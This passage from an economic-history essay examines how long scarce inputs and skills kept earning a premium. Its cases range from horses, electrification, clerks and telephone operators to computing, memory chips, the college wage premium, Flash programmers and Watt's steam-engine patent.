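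Horses were probably a complement to the railway, since passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. In 1910, after decades of railway building, 3.45 million horses were still at work off American farms. But horses were probably not a bottleneck for long. Farmers in every state bred them, and Missouri and its neighbours shipped them all over the country. When prices fell in the mid-1890s, breeders cut back sharply, as they would in a competitive market. The price-to-cost ratio covers only the tractor era, so horses may still have earned a premium in some years of the railway boom.

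Farms with early tractors also needed horses, because tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops until the McCormick-Deering Farmall went on sale in 1924. In 1940, about four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Better tractors took over one job after another, so horses gradually changed from a complement to tractors into a substitute for them.

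Horses most likely earned a premium during the First World War, when a shortage of them helped Ford sell its small Fordson tractor, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Breeders did not expect any premium to last. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. The price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925.

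Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a permanent 10 percent fall in the price-to-cost ratio cut the number of colts per horse by 7 to 9 percent over about three years. This is a rare direct measurement of a supply response, and the response was fast for an animal that takes three years to raise.

Breeding of work animals declined as farmers bought tractors instead, but officials misread the decline as a sign of a coming shortage. The US Department of Agriculture warned of one in the mid-1920s, and in 1931 it reported that breeders were producing only about half the colts needed to keep numbers steady. Breeding and the price-to-cost ratio recovered a little in the mid-1930s and then fell again. Low production of an input can reflect falling demand rather than a bottleneck.

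Making tractors was profitable enough that the number of American manufacturers rose from 15 in 1910 to 186 in 1921. Then farm incomes collapsed, Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395 in January 1922, and about two-thirds of the manufacturers had left by 1924. Rapid entry had removed high margins for a while, but competition weakened afterwards. International Harvester had 60 percent of the market for wheeled tractors in 1929, and tractor prices barely fell in the Depression.

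In the cotton South, the scarce input was people to pick the crop. Tractors could prepare the fields, but a landowner who dismissed workers in spring might have nobody to pick the cotton in autumn. Landowners therefore preferred to keep workers on annual contracts, which was one reason they were slow to buy tractors. Because these contracts secured labour for the whole year, workers did not necessarily earn more for the few weeks when they were essential.

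Cheap horses slowed the spread of tractors in the South as well. Horse prices in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3 percent of farms there had a tractor. Northern farmers and city businesses needed fewer horses, and Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the animals they took as trade-ins to southern buyers. Feed also became cheaper, because each horse replaced freed about three acres of crops a year. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, after prices had begun to fall, and did not drop below 3 million until 1960. Hand weavers also kept working long after their premium had gone, so the number of horses or weavers still at work is a poor guide to when they stopped being scarce.

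## Which skills and supplies stayed scarce as electricity spread?

American office workers earned the clearest premium of the electrical age, with pay far above that of factory workers from at least 1890 until the First World War. The gap had halved by the mid-1920s, mostly because high schools had spread, and electricity probably contributed little to the change. Factories also lacked, for decades, the buildings, engineers and cheap power they needed to use electric motors. These shortages held back output, but there is much less evidence that anyone earned a premium from them.

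### Factories had to be rebuilt first

Manufacturers could buy electric generators for industrial use from the 1870s, but American factories gained little from electricity for a long time. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups in the 1920s, so the cause was probably something most factories had in common.

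The delay had a lot to do with how power reached the machines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. The first owners to electrify swapped the engine for a motor and kept the shafts, which all had to turn even when only a few machines were in use. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, owners who switched to electric motors were often disappointed with the savings.

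The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the full shift from shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them and rearrange one department without stopping the rest.

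To get all of these gains, an owner had to build a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how the best electric factories appeared first in booming industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere they appeared only as old buildings wore out. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports that motors provided less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 55 percent in 1919. By 1929 the figure was nearly 80 percent. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

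Electricity's share of the 1920s boom is uncertain. Ding cites an estimate by the economic historian Crafts that electricity accounted for 47 percent of the growth in American income per person between 1919 and 1929, or 0.98 percentage points a year. Without indirect benefits, such as savings on buildings and lessons that firms learned from each other, the contribution falls to about 0.3 points. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the general improvement in factories Crafts credits to motors.

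David and Wright also emphasize the rise in real wages. After 1920, an hour of factory work bought 50 to 70 percent more than it had a decade earlier, largely because World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and trying to keep workers longer. Real wages jumped in Britain too, which suggests that American electrification did not cause the rise.

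The redesigned factory was a bottleneck for thirty years, but it is hard to see who could have charged a premium for it, since machine builders and architects sold only parts of it and nobody owned the idea. Ford had combined electric motors with a moving assembly line at its Highland Park plant by the start of the First World War, and the method spread quickly in the 1920s because Ford openly explained it. Firms that rebuilt early may have earned extra profit until their competitors caught up, but productivity figures for whole industries can't show whether they did.

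### Did power itself stay scarce?

Jovanovic and Rousseau calculate that the price of electricity relative to other consumer prices fell about tenfold between 1903 and 2000, halving roughly every 29 years on average. Since electricity use grew enormously over the same period, suppliers must have expanded fast enough to meet demand at lower prices.

The early figures are too sparse to rule out a brief shortage. For the years before 1926, Jovanovic and Rousseau have prices only for 1903, 1907, 1917 and 1922, and they fill the gaps by assuming steady change. Their series could therefore miss a few years of very expensive power during the war. The prices are also averages over all customers, so they do not show what a factory paid.

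Jovanovic and Rousseau find that the price of electricity fell about as fast as the price of industrial equipment in general. For 1902 to 1946, however, they had no good equipment prices and used the price of electricity instead, so for those years they compare the price of electricity with itself.

David and Wright date the important change to the years after 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Around the same time, central power stations overtook factories' own generators. Utilities had built larger plants and longer transmission lines, and they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier for holding companies to raise money and run regional networks. Wartime inflation may have caused part of the fall in real rates, since regulated prices tend to adjust slowly.

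A falling price does not rule out a premium, because the cost of generating power may have fallen even faster. But high prices were probably not what held factories back after 1917.

A country can end a shortage of power quickly once others have worked out how, as Britain did. In the early 1920s, its electricity still came mostly from small, local suppliers. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. The United States had taken more than thirty years to get from its first large central station, which opened in New York in 1882, to the cheap power of the late 1910s.

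British manufacturing productivity growth also rose, from 0.6 percent a year before 1913 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. That was still far below the American rate in the 1920s, although the machines and the power were similar. David and Wright suspect the workforce was one reason. British apprenticeships were in decline, and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

### Engineers and electricians

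David argued that the new factories could spread only once enough architects and electrical engineers had learned in practice how to build them. If so, these people should have been expensive to hire while owners were converting their plants.

Pay records that would directly test whether electrical skills stayed scarce are hard to find. The wage series in Goldin (1998), *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*, cover office and factory workers but do not separate out electricians or electrical engineers. The closest substitute there is labourers' pay as a share of more skilled factory workers' pay, which was 50 percent in 1914, 58 percent in 1919 and 51 percent in 1926. If electrification had made skilled factory workers in general scarcer, labourers should have fallen further behind, but the gap in 1926 was almost the same as in 1914.

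This is weak evidence about electricians, because the figures combine them with every other craft. A premium of 20 or 30 percent for a small group would hardly change the average. The comparison provides no evidence about engineers, who are a separate profession.

Ding argues that countries gained more economically from a general purpose technology by training many ordinary engineers who could adapt it to different industries than by inventing it or leading in science. The main evidence for the decades before 1914 concerns mechanical engineers and machine tools, because Ding finds that electricity arrived too late to explain why the American economy overtook Britain's.

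In 1870, the United States had fewer than half as many machinists as blacksmiths. By 1910, it had nearly twice as many machinists as blacksmiths. The number of American engineering schools grew from six in 1862, when Congress passed the Morrill Act to fund colleges with grants of federal land, to 126 in 1917. By 1906, the country had 14,130 engineering students, about ten times as many as Britain. Ding cites a study by Maloney and Caicedo, which found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialized decades later. The number of engineers was more strongly linked to income than to patents, which suggests that engineers mattered more for adopting technology than for inventing it.

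The spread of the new methods depended on more than the number of engineers. Between the wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States, but its universities had weaker ties with industry, and the new methods spread less widely there.

Ding disagrees with David and Wright about which training mattered. Ding points out that years of schooling per worker rose by about the same factor in Britain and America between 1870 and 1929, so general education can't explain why America pulled ahead. David and Wright emphasize high schools. They think employers in electrified plants wanted people who could read, calculate and learn new routines, and treated a high school education as a sign of these abilities.

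The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Ding focuses mostly on the period before 1914, and David and Wright on the 1920s. Neither covers engineers' pay. American engineers plausibly earned only a small premium because the country trained so many, but it could also have trained so many because higher pay attracted students for fifty years.

### Office workers earned a large premium until the war

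Goldin compares the pay of clerks, typists, secretaries and bookkeepers with that of production workers in manufacturing. Office jobs generally required some high school and most factory jobs did not, so the pay gap roughly measures what a high school education was worth. The data come from ten sources, including censuses of manufactures and state surveys, and mostly cover large cities. The table shows how much more office workers earned than production workers of the same sex.

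| Years | Male clerks | Female clerks | Male clerks and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–95 | 69% | 89% | 139% |
| 1909–14 | 67% | 101% | 135% |
| 1919 | 20% | 53% | 82% |
| 1923–29 | 11% | 48% | 62% |
| 1939 | 15% | 56% | 66% |

*The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (Goldin and Katz, 1995) reports that clerks earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890 and about one and a half times as much in the late 1920s. These summary figures describe women best. Male clerks' pay ended up much closer to that of factory workers.

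In all three columns, the premium had fallen to about half its peak or less by 1923 to 1929. That took about thirty to thirty-five years from 1890, when the series begins, but nearly all of the fall came after 1914. The premium may be older than 1890. Clerks at US Army forts earned about 2.1 times as much as production workers in the 1850s. Goldin thinks the premium for similar clerks was higher, and possibly much higher, by the early 1900s, after large companies with a lot of paperwork had appeared.

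Part of the pay gap only compensated clerks for their extra schooling. To earn a 6 percent annual return on four extra years of school, a clerk would need to make about 26 percent more than someone who went straight to work. Male clerks earned a premium beyond that return of about 40 percentage points before the war and none in the 1920s, even though the difference in schooling had narrowed to about three years by then. But clerks could become supervisors, and the series that includes supervisors still shows a gap of 62 percent. Goldin concludes that high school still paid well in 1939.

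### The war started the fall and high schools made it last

The First World War raised the pay of unskilled workers relative to that of other workers. In *The Returns to Skill in the United States across the Twentieth Century*, Goldin and Katz find that American pay gaps narrowed in several steps in the first half of the century, each during the disruption of a war. The war might therefore explain the fall in office pay.

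This explanation is hard to reconcile with later wages, because labourers had lost their wartime gains by 1926 but office workers never got their old premium back. The supply of high school graduates relative to other workers grew by only 16 percent between 1890 and 1910, then by 40 percent in the 1910s and 50 percent in the 1920s. Goldin and Katz estimate that limits on immigration, which reduced the number of less educated workers, account for only an eighth of the change in relative supply.

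The premium fell about equally across office jobs, which is evidence against another possible cause, new office machines. Before calculators, bookkeepers who could add long columns of figures in their heads may have earned extra for it, while typists used much the same machines in 1925 as in 1895. If machines had caused the fall, it should have been much larger for bookkeepers. Female typists and stenographers earned 2.1 times as much as female production workers in 1895 and 1.64 times as much in 1926.

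Britain made secondary schooling free much later, through the Education Act of 1944, and the premium for British clerks fell sharply in the 1950s. The premium lasted about thirty years longer in the country that was slower to build schools. Two countries are a small sample, but office technology does not easily explain the difference, since both had it.

The American premium lasted more than twenty years, even though an individual could finish high school in four, mainly because it took so long to set up the schools. In the 1890s, most high schools prepared students for college and taught subjects such as Latin and ancient history, which were little use in an office. There was no recommended national standard for graduation until 1902. Many rural school districts were too small to support a high school, and their residents often resisted mergers because they wanted to keep control of the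 local elementary school. States gradually required these districts to pay for their students to attend high school elsewhere, as Nebraska did in 1907 and Iowa in 1913.

The training time for one person can therefore be a poor guide to how long a skill stays scarce. The estimates of about six to twelve years for engineers in section two assume that the universities already exist. When a country has to create a new kind of school first, the wait can be several times as long. Skills can also become scarce again. Goldin and Katz (2007) found in *The Race between Education and Technology* that slower growth in the number of college graduates was a major reason the college wage premium rose after 1980.

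### How much of the premium came from electricity?

Electricity probably explains very little of the wage premium for office workers. That premium was already near its height in the early 1890s, when electric motors provided almost none of the power in factories. Demand for clerks came mainly from the growth of large companies, department stores and mail-order businesses. Clerical workers rose from under 5 percent of non-farm employees in 1900 to 11 percent in 1920.

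Education also paid well in places that electricity had barely reached. Using Iowa's 1915 state census, which asked residents about their schooling and income, Goldin and Katz calculate in *Education and Income in the Early Twentieth Century* that a year of high school or college raised men's earnings by about 11 percent. The gains were substantial even for farmers.

Electricity may have mattered more after the wage premium for high school graduates fell. In the 1920s, makers of electrical machinery and other new products began to hire graduates for factory jobs because they had become cheaper to employ. By 1939 the premium had stopped falling, even though far more young people were finishing school. Goldin and Katz attribute the halt to growing demand from manufacturers. Electrification may therefore have kept an old premium from disappearing, but there is little sign that it created one.

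### Telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, worried that it would eventually have to hire most of the suitable young women in the country's cities as operators. Operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of customers, so a city with 45,000 telephones has over a billion. Large cities needed better operators and more of them for each customer.

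In 1889, Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. Yet only about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

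Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain why AT&T took so long to automate its switchboards despite having plenty of money and its own equipment factory. Early automatic switches worked no better than operators, and AT&T's tests in the early 1900s were disappointing. Operators also timed calls for billing, helped callers who were lost and handled emergencies, so AT&T had to find other ways to do this work.

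Telephone numbers were also a problem, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers on the dial, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. The company also had to rewire its exchanges, print new directories and teach millions of people to dial.

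These obstacles explain the delay until about 1920 better than the slow spread afterwards. Automatic switching saved the most money in large cities, where manual work was most complicated, and little in small towns, so AT&T converted small exchanges only as the equipment improved or the towns grew. Meanwhile, it kept hiring operators. Their number across the telephone industry rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, a decade after automation had begun.

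AT&T complained that competition for workers was pushing up operators' wages, but there is little evidence that operators earned a large premium in those years. Feigenbaum and Gross found no link between the timing of automation in a city and its employment rate, a rough measure of how hard it was to find workers. Part of the shortage was AT&T's own doing, because it hired almost only young, white, American-born women who met strict standards and was slow to accept anyone else.

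The automation of telephone exchanges also suggests that operators did not earn a large premium over other jobs open to them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities before and after their exchanges switched to dial. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the employment rate for women of that age did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. If operators had earned such a premium, the women who would have taken those jobs should have lost more.

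Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after a city switched, they were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Like the hand-loom weavers, they suffered much of the harm caused by the machine that replaced them, but they had probably never had anything like the weavers' golden age.

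## Why did computers get cheap while some computing skills stayed expensive?

Computing power got cheap because manufacturers increased the supply faster than buyers found valuable new uses for it. The supply of skilled people was harder to expand. The wage premium for American college graduates grew from about 1980, mainly because their numbers were growing more slowly than before, and it was still high in 2017. Individual technical skills often went out of date within a few years, but employers then paid well for the skills that replaced them.

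### Computing power lost value as it spread

An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to an essay by Jones summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Over fifty years, that is a doubling about every two years.

The income of computer owners did not grow in proportion to computing power, because prices fell so fast. In Jones's chart, information technology's share of American value added peaked at just under 4.5 percent in 2000 and has since fallen to about 3 percent. American output has grown by about 2 percent a year after inflation since then, so the total income from computers is only about a tenth higher than in 2000.

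In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell offers what he calls a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, "every 18 months, the value of computation halves." In a competitive market, the price of a unit of computing is about what it costs to make, and also about what its least valuable use is worth to a buyer. People did the most valuable calculations first. As the price fell, they added calculations that had not been worth paying for before, so the last unit of computing was worth less and less.

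People also kept finding new uses for computers, or computers' share of income would have fallen much further. If Trammell's rule had held from 2000 to 2025, the amount of computing in use would have grown about a hundred-thousand-fold. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the two-input example in section one, that growth would have reduced computers' share of income to almost zero. The share actually fell by a third, which the same formula gives only if the elasticity is about 0.96. Trammell's rule is rough, but the result hardly depends on it, since the elasticity would still be about 0.94 if computing had grown only a thousandfold.

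In Jones and Tonetti's model, each task that computers already do earns a shrinking share of income as computing gets cheaper, but firms keep moving new tasks to computers, which pushes computing's total share back up. The new tasks had the larger effect in the 1990s, and the price declines have had the larger effect since 2000. Trammell's rule therefore depends on new uses appearing slowly. Patel gave Trammell a possible exception, Nvidia's H100 chip for AI, which costs more to rent now than it did three years ago.

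For most of this period, computing was too plentiful to be a bottleneck. Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make the American economy only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of output and everything else would still be scarce. Jones adds that although a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Some firms and workers in the computer industry did well even as prices collapsed. IBM, Microsoft and Intel earned large profits because they were sole suppliers, not because capacity was slow to expand. Workers also received a steady share of the industry's value. Trammell estimates that capital receives about half the value of American computer and electronic products across the whole supply chain, which leaves about half for labour.

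### Memory chips had short booms and deep gluts

Memory chips also got much cheaper over the decades, with several interruptions. In 1985 a glut of DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, drove Intel and most other American producers out of the business. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on minimum prices for Japanese chips, and Japanese firms held back production. When demand for personal computers recovered, chips ran short, and prices rose steeply in 1987 and 1988. New capacity, some of it in South Korea, brought prices down again from 1989. The shortage lasted about two years and would probably have been milder without the trade agreement.

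A mid-1990s boom in DRAM ended in 1996, when prices fell by well over half. The next large shortage for which profits are easy to follow began in mid-2016. By then Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made nearly all the world's DRAM. Prices roughly doubled in two years as data centres and phone makers bought more memory, then fell sharply from late 2018.

| Year | SK Hynix's operating profit (trillion won) |
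|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.3 |
| 2017 | 13.7 |
| 2018 | 20.8 |
| 2019 | 2.7 |

SK Hynix's profit fell by far more than half within a year of its peak, about three years after the shortage began. The company also sells flash memory, so the figures do not isolate DRAM. They overstate the premium too, because operating profit includes the ordinary return on expensive factories. There was probably no premium left in 2019.

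These cycles fit the model in section two, in which suppliers respond strongly but late. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so firms that order one at the height of a boom often finish it after the boom has ended. The 2016–18 shortage was not much longer than the one in the 1980s, even though there were only three producers instead of many more. Three booms are a small sample, and the demand for AI behind the 2026 shortage may last longer than the demand for phones did.

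### The college premium grew for decades

College graduates in the United States earned about 49 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and about 96 percent more in 2017, according to figures in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020). The premium had returned to its 1915 level by 2005, and by 2017 it was higher than in 1914.

The premium was about 23 percentage points in 1979 and 70 in 2017, after subtracting the same 26 percent return on four years of study used for office workers in section four. These figures do not account for tuition.

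Goldin and Katz explain the rise in the college wage premium by comparing growth in demand for graduates with growth in their supply. Assuming that technology raises demand at a fairly steady rate, they test how well changes in supply account for the premium between 1915 and 2005. In their preferred estimate, a 10 percent increase in the number of college workers relative to other workers lowers the premium by about 6 percent. The premium rose even though this estimate implies an elasticity of substitution of 1.64, which means employers can replace graduates with other workers fairly easily.

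Slower growth in the supply of college workers is the main reason. Their relative number grew 3.77 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, but only 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2005. Given the estimated effect of supply on pay, this slowdown added about 1.1 percentage points a year to the growth in graduates' relative pay. That pay rose 0.9 percent a year, so it would have fallen slightly if supply had kept growing at the earlier rate.

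Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the change in the premium's trend after 1979 to slower growth in supply, and the rest to faster growth in demand. Computers probably contributed to that demand. Studies of banks and valve makers found that new technology led employers to want more educated workers, and tax incentives to invest in information technology had a similar effect. But the estimated growth in demand for graduates slowed in the early 1990s, when computers were spreading quickly. Goldin and Katz suggest that graduates had become a more varied group by then, and that demand stayed very strong for people with higher degrees or degrees from selective colleges.

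Measuring from 1979 makes the rise in the college wage premium look larger. In the 1970s, many union contracts raised wages with inflation and expected productivity growth. Productivity growth then slowed, but the contracts took time to change, so workers without degrees did unusually well. Part of the premium's jump in the early 1980s was therefore a return to normal. The premium kept growing long after that, so this explains only some of the increase.

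The high premium didn't bring in enough new graduates because growth in schooling had slowed. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, a gain of 0.79 years per decade. Schooling then barely changed for people born between 1951 and 1966. It rose again for later births, but the average gain between the 1951 and 1987 births was only 0.29 years per decade. People born between 1951 and 1966 reached college age between about 1969 and 1984, and many of them chose whether to go when the premium was low or falling. People work for about forty years, so a generation with fewer graduates holds down supply for a long time, and even a large increase in enrolment changes the workforce slowly.

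The high school premium took 30 to 35 years to halve, counting from 1890. The college premium had roughly doubled after 38 years, so it has no half-life yet. The college premium is strong evidence that a premium on a broad skill can last for decades, but weaker evidence about any particular occupation, because graduates do very different work. Between 1980 and 2017, the gain in pay from an extra year of college rose from about 8 percent to 15 percent, and the gain from an extra year of postgraduate study from about 7 percent to 19 percent. Most of the rise in wage inequality since 2000 has been among people with similar levels of education.

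### Technical skills go out of date

Computer science and engineering graduates start their careers with a large lead in pay, which then shrinks. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, link this to how quickly employers change the skills they ask for. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

Deming and Noray compared 22.7 million job adverts from 2007 and 2019, which Burning Glass Technologies had collected from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. The company's software turned the text of each advert into a list of required skills, about nine on average. Deming and Noray counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was either absent in 2007 or at least 20 times more common by 2019. A skill was old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had disappeared or become at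 least five times rarer by 2019.

In 2019, 47 percent of adverts for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in fields such as education and law. The programming language Python was among the fastest-growing software skills. About 16 percent of computer and mathematical adverts in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. The share of STEM adverts that listed machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9 to 20.4 percent.

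Deming and Noray also scored each occupation on how much its skills had changed. They added up the changes in the share of adverts mentioning each skill, counting falls as positive. For example, an occupation scores 1 if mentions of one skill fall from 60 to 10 percent of adverts and mentions of another rise from zero to 50 percent. Computer occupations scored 4.8, the average was 3.0, and schoolteachers scored 1.6.

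The pay data come from a large government survey of American households from 2009 to 2017. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, and 33 percent more by age 50. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), reports a much faster decline, with the return to applied STEM degrees falling by more than half in the first ten years of work. In the published paper, the lead halved that fast only for people who worked in computing or engineering but had studied something else, falling from about 40 to 20 percent within a decade. The published estimates are safer to use, and they suggest that a technical degree keeps much of its value even though the advantage of working in a technical job fades quickly.

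The fading does not require any shortage to end. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is:

pay = w × (H + (t − 1)·a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

Here w is the going rate for skill in that career, H is what the worker learned at college, a is how much they learn each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose two workers know the same amount and learn equally fast, but one's career pays 40 percent more at the start. If 3.5 percent of tasks change each year in that career and 2 percent in the other, the lead falls to 20 percent after ten years, even though the going rate for skill stays the same in both careers.

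Deming and Noray's data compare people of different ages over the same few years. If a programmer aged 35 has a smaller earnings lead than one aged 23, the older programmer's skills are probably out of date. To tell whether a shortage has ended, we would need to compare the earnings lead of new graduates with that of new graduates ten years before. That lead may not have shrunk, because young STEM workers were also relatively well paid in the 1980s, when the computer revolution was changing technical jobs quickly. Employers could therefore pay a lasting premium for the newest skills even though no individual worker kept it for long.

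Deming and Noray suggest that this is why employers complain about a shortage of STEM workers even though many graduates leave the field. In their account, only STEM workers with the newest skills are scarce. Some of the decline in pay could also come from the ablest workers leaving, which would lower average pay among those who remain even if nobody's skills had gone out of date. Workers who scored higher on an aptitude test were more likely to start in STEM jobs, but by 40 they were no more likely than others to be in one. The decline remained when Deming and Noray tried different assumptions about people missing from the pay data, but they could not fully separate the effect of aging skills from the effect of who leaves.

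### How Flash lost its market

Adobe Flash was a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and web applications, and learning it well took months or years. In April 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the iPhone and iPad would not support it. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, found that openings for Flash work on a large freelancing website fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015.

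Pay for Flash work did not fall. The number of applicants per opening also stayed about the same, because Flash specialists moved to other work and new freelancers avoided Flash. Many specialists began to move while there were still plenty of openings. Horton and Tambe compared Flash specialists with freelancers who had similar experience and pay before the announcement but specialized in other technical skills. The Flash specialists were no more likely to leave the website, so pay did not hold steady just because the least successful ones left.

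Outcomes differed by age, which the average does not show. Younger workers' pay rose modestly, while older workers appear to have lost both pay and hours. In the published version, Horton and Tambe (2025) explain this by what workers expect to learn. A job that teaches a useful skill is worth more than its wage, so once Flash had no future, Flash jobs became less attractive at the same pay. Younger workers wanted higher pay to take them, while older workers cared less about learning because they had fewer years left to use a new skill.

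This is good evidence that demand for a skill can disappear without pay collapsing for the workers who had it, at least when they can move to other work. Demand for other programming skills was growing, and freelancers could switch skills from one project to the next. Lancashire's hand-loom weavers had few alternatives. But because the comparison group had similar pay to begin with, the study can't show whether Flash specialists had earned a premium before 2010.

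As programmers left Flash, employers also lost one reason to keep using it. Cheap horses had slowed the spread of tractors in the American South, and cheap hand weavers had delayed power looms in Ulster. Flash programmers never became cheap, so firms could not save on wages by staying with Flash.

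## When has a single owner kept a bottleneck scarce?

Single owners have kept bottlenecks scarce for decades, because their rivals needed something they could not simply build. The Bell System dominated American telephone equipment for about a century, while the memory chip shortage of 2016–18 lasted about as long as it takes to build a factory. How long control lasted depended mainly on what kept rivals out.

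| Bottleneck | Control began | What kept rivals out | What ended or weakened control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulton and Watt's steam engine | 1775 | A patent | Expiry in 1800, after income had already fallen |
| Electric utility holding companies | Early 1900s | Exclusive local franchises | A 1935 law, after a financial crash |
| Bell System telephone equipment | 1880s | Patents, then ownership of the main customers | A breakup in 1984 |
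| Microsoft and Intel's PC platform | Early 1990s | A standard that users and programmers shared | Phones and web services, but only in part |

### Boulton and Watt charged for the coal their engine saved

Before James Watt's engine, the steam engines that pumped water out of British mines used huge amounts of coal because each stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder. In 1769 Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt became partners with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer. Their best customers were the copper mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in coal by sea.

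The mine owners paid for the parts and construction of each engine. Boulton and Watt made their money from a yearly fee for using the design, which they called a premium. O'Sullivan (2021), in *Power & Profit*, explains how they set it:

premium = ⅓ × (coal that older engines would burn − coal that Watt's engine burns) × price of coal

For the Chasewater mine, they calculated that Watt's engine would burn 2.5 weys (an old unit) of coal a day, while two older engines would burn 6.5 weys to do the same work. The 4 weys saved were worth £10.30 a day, or £3,090 a year. The partners' third would be £1,030 a year.

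The mine owners complained about this formula almost from the start, and O'Sullivan thinks they had a point. No mine could have afforded to run older engines on that scale, so part of the saving was imaginary. At the Poldice mine in 1785 and 1786, the full premium on one engine would have been 80 to 100 percent of the cost of its coal. Poldice, like other mines, negotiated a lower payment.

Boulton and Watt's receipts from Cornwall peaked at £9,241 in 1786, fell fairly steadily, and stopped in the 1790s, when the partners had to sue for what they were owed. Their patent was still in force, but the mines were no longer profitable. A rival on the Welsh island of Anglesey was digging copper near the surface without steam engines, and by the mid-1780s his output was about 60 percent of Cornwall's. By 1787 all but one of the major Cornish mines were making large losses, and some had stopped their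 engines. The owner of a scarce input cannot collect more than its users can afford, as with the builder and the plasterers in section one.

Some mines also installed engines that infringed the patent. The courts upheld it in 1799, but it expired the next year, and Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt. By then, falling demand and the mines' resistance had already ended most of the income from the patent.

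### Did Watt's patent delay better engines?

Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that Watt's patent held back steam technology because it was very broad and Boulton and Watt refused to license it to other engineers. Jonathan Hornblower, for example, developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781 but could not freely improve it. Nuvolari lists only two steam patents by Cornish engineers from the 31 years of Watt's patent, both Hornblower's, and six from 1802 to 1810.

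The engines improved more slowly. Engineers measured efficiency by "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. Watt's best design reached 26 million. For about a decade after 1800, Cornish mine owners were content to save the premiums and neglected their engines. In 1811, mine managers began to publish monthly reports on how each engine performed. Around the same time, the engineer Richard Trevithick put up a high-pressure pumping engine and left others free to copy it. Average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million between about 1821 and 1844. The delay suggests that the patent's expiry made faster progress possible but was not enough to cause it.

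Other historians doubt that the patent did much harm. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame the slow arrival of high-pressure steam on other causes, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. They think the patent may even have encouraged Trevithick, who was looking for a way around it. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a chapter based on new archival material, argues that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license, and that the patent helped them develop and sell the engine.

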